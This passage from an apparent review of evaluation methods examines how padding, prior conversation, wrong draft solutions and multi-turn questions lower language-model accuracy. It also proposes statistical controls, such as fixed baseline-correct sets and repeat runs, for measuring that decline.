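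The results for larger models are less clear. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 solved every addition question with up to 30,000 tokens of whitespace. Claude's figures for addition and HumanEval are identical at every length, probably because of a copying error. The shared baseline of 90.2% corresponds to solving 148 of HumanEval's 164 problems, so the addition figures are likely the wrong ones. Claude's MMLU accuracy fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests refusals or unreadable answers more than poor reasoning. The study has no recitation results for these three models.

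#### Results from 2026

Later studies have found different amounts of harm from padding. In the pseudo-word tests described earlier, the padding mostly had little effect on average accuracy. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested models on prompts containing many items to process. Adding irrelevant text raised the average item from 136 to 326 tokens, but success rates stayed about the same. But the additions were short, and a label marked where the irrelevant text ended, which may have made it easy to ignore.

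*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) found a larger effect. On the simplest logic questions, accuracy was 99.1% when the typical prompt was 133 tokens and 85.5% when it was 2,604. In the longer version, easy and hard questions shared the same context, so the researchers could separate the effect of length from that of the number of reasoning steps. Longer prompts and additional steps lowered accuracy by comparable amounts. Distracting content in the extra text may also have lowered accuracy, so the result doesn't fully isolate the effect of length.

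### Following the same questions to longer lengths

An evaluator who tests several lengths should fix the baseline-correct set at the shortest length and use it throughout. The evaluator can then count the questions in that set that the model answers correctly at the length being tested ("right at this length"), or only those it has not missed at any length so far ("right at every length so far").

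The second count can never rise, because one wrong answer removes a question permanently. Suppose the model from the 600/200/200 example answers 700 questions correctly at the shortest length, and longer inputs don't affect it.

| Input length | Right at this length | Right at every length so far |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 650 (92.9%) | 650 (92.9%) |
| 16,000 tokens | 650 (92.9%) | 625 (89.3%) |
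| 32,000 tokens | 650 (92.9%) | about 613 (87.5%) |
| 64,000 tokens | 650 (92.9%) | about 606 (86.6%) |

Chance produces the entire decline in the last column, though it looks like steady damage from length. The model misses half of the 100 borderline questions at each new length, and a question missed once stays out of the count even if the model later answers it correctly. Testing more lengths would lower the count further, as adding settings did for the question instability of personas.

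The running count can also hide real harm. Suppose a context of 64,000 tokens lowers the model's probability of answering each borderline question correctly from 50% to 20%. The number of correct answers at that length falls from 650 to 620, but the running count falls by only about four, because most of the borderline questions have already dropped out of it by chance.

If a question's solve probability is p at the shortest length and q₁ to qₖ at the longer lengths, "right at this length" estimates E[p × qₖ] / E[p], while the running count estimates E[p × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ] / E[p]. The control for the first is one repeat run at the shortest length, and the control for the second is k repeat runs at that length, counting only questions answered correctly in every run. The running count is still useful when an answer needs to stay correct throughout a growing conversation.

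### Unrelated conversation before a question

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues, 2025) placed earlier conversation before the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, for a total of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Six models, all now old, answered each question three times per condition. When the earlier conversation was unrelated, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.3% at 4,000 tokens and stayed between 45% and 46% at every longer length.

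The researchers guess that a short conversation is enough to flip the correct answers a model was unsure of, while its confident ones stay correct even with 64,000 tokens. They say this needs more study. The same plateau would appear if having any earlier conversation at all caused a one-time drop, or if losses and gains cancelled out.

Repeated runs could test the guess. As described earlier, the evaluator would split each question's runs without conversation, using ten to sort the questions by how often the model solves them and ten others as the baseline. The evaluator would then run each question ten times at every conversation length. If the guess is right, scores on questions the model solves five to eight times out of ten should fall at 4,000 tokens and then level off, while scores on questions it always solves should barely change at any length.

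*Reasoning Shift* (2026) comes close to this test. It ran 30 olympiad-style mathematics problems 50 times each, with and without a long input, and grouped them by baseline accuracy. Accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard problems. Regression to the mean can't explain this pattern. If the same runs were used both to group the problems and as the baseline, it would have exaggerated the fall on easy problems and hidden it on hard ones. Models also wrote less reasoning after longer inputs, which may be why accuracy fell. A few hundred tokens of distracting text cut the average length of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and larger inputs cut it by 50%.

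#### Answers in the wrong format

In another experiment, Hankache and colleagues filled the conversation history with multiple-choice questions and answers, and gave the task instructions only at the top. With 64,000 tokens of questions from non-science subjects, Gemini Flash's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 12.8%. When they repeated the instructions just before the final question, it scored 43.8%. After reading the replies, they identified formatting as the main cause of the drop, which is consistent with a score below guessing.

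The two prompts are almost equally long, so comparing them is a good control for where the instructions appear. The study also compares different kinds of history at equal length. But it has no neutral filler, so it can't show how much of the loss after unrelated chat comes from length rather than the chat itself.

### Wrong attempts left in the prompt

Earlier conversation can also contain mistakes about the problem the model is solving. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models one or two incorrect draft solutions to a problem, asked them to check the drafts, and then had them solve the problem. The researchers ran each problem 16 times with drafts and 16 times without. The table shows results for two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

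| Model | AIME 2024 subset, without and with one wrong draft | AIME 2025 subset, without and with one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8%, then 98.8% | 94.2%, then 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8%, then 88.1% | 87.5%, then 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3%, then 43.8% | 66.8%, then 55.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9%, then 17.5% | 51.9%, then 18.8% |

The paper marks these subsets with a star. They contain only the problems on which the three best open-weight models on each test together gave at least two correct and two incorrect answers, which left 10 problems from 2024 and 13 from 2025. These are not baseline-correct sets, because the selection depends on other models' answers and a weak model may never solve some of the problems. The rule also excludes problems that the three models nearly always solve, so the score declines on these subsets don't apply to the full competition. For GPT-OSS-20B,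 the averages imply a conditional loss of at least 66% on the 2024 subset.

The paper's confidence intervals are far too narrow. On a larger test with 569 questions, some are only ±0.02 points, which is about two answers out of 9,104. Chance, or the choice of a few particular problems, could easily explain the small changes for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The drops for GPT-OSS-20B are much more convincing because they are large and appear on all eight tests.

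Cheng and colleagues did not include a control with neutral text of the same length, and they changed the instructions when they added the draft. On 21 problems from another competition, GPT-OSS-20B scored 58.6% without a draft, 20.5% with a wrong draft and an instruction to check it, and 42.3% with a wrong draft but no such instruction. More than half of the fall therefore depended on the instruction. On GPQA, however, removing the instruction lowered Nemotron-7B's score from 35.3% to 27.5%.

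The drafts' content clearly matters as well. Correct drafts generally raised accuracy, so the harm doesn't come just from having a draft in the prompt, although a correct draft isn't neutral because it gives away the answer. In an arithmetic puzzle, the models' new solutions were structurally closer to the wrong draft than solutions written without it were, which ordinary padding wouldn't cause.

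Removing earlier replies from real conversations often does no harm. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced each of the model's replies with a one-sentence summary and asked GPT-5 to compare the new answers with those based on the full history. Across four models, including GPT-5.2, the answers based on summaries were often as good or better. In one conversation, a model had carried a setting from its earlier code into a new program where it was wrong, and it avoided the mistake when the earlier reply was removed. But shortening the history removes both length and errors, so the study can't separate their effects, and a judge's preferences don't measure how often a model fails questions it previously answered correctly. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) also didn't control for length when they tested user pushback in *Knowledge After Collapse*,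 where Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 of 46 questions correctly with the full history and 42 with a short neutral one.

### Questions spread over several turns

When a user reveals a question over several messages, a system that searches for documents can fail in two ways. It may search with an incomplete or awkward query, or the model may have all the documents and still not combine them. Handa and Azad (2026) separate these failures in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* using 750 questions that each require several facts. They gave ten models either the original question, the same information as a list of clues in one message, or one clue per message. The drop in score from the original question to the list shows the effect of rewording, and the further change from the list to separate messages shows the effect of spreading the clues over turns.

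The scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. When the search query included every user message so far, the average score was 5.1 points (11.7%) lower with the clues in separate messages than with the original question. GPT-5.6 Luna, the highest-scoring model, lost 5.4 points. The cause of the drop depended on the search method. With BM25, which matches words, rewording lowered the score by 11.7 points, but spreading the clues over turns raised it by 5.2 because the system could search again after each message. With HippoRAG, which first picks out the names in a query, rewording lowered the score by only 1.4 points, and spreading the clues lowered it by another 3.4.

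To test directly how well the models used evidence, Handa and Azad kept only the pairs of conversations in which both versions had retrieved every supporting passage. These made up 24.4% of the 225,000 pairs. F1 still fell from 73.7 to 62.1 (the 95% interval for the drop was 9.9 to 13.4 points). This check uses the same conversations that produced the answers, whereas the recitation test for padded prompts was run separately.

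The 11.6-point fall is larger than the overall average partly because the models started with a higher score on these pairs, 73.7 compared with about 44 on all questions. As a share of the starting score, the loss is 16% on these pairs and 12% on all questions. The filter also favors questions that need fewer passages, and almost no pairs passed it for questions that link four facts. It doesn't require the model to have answered the original question correctly, so the result isn't a conditional loss. Five runs per question would be enough to calculate one and subtract the repeat-run loss.

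The scoring may understate the harm because each conversation gets the score of its best answer, and separate messages give the model more chances to answer. The study also has no single-message version padded to the length of the whole conversation, so the loss on the matched pairs could come from length, scattered evidence or the model's own earlier mistakes.

One remedy was to repeat all the earlier clues in each message. This made the user's messages longer, but it recovered 94% to 117% of the loss with three of the seven search methods. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the loss with those methods, though the repeated clues also gave the search a more complete query.

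Spreading the clues over separate messages can also make answers less reliable. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points this way, but the gap between its better and worse runs on the same question grew from 7.6 to 15.0 points, because the better runs improved and the worse ones deteriorated.
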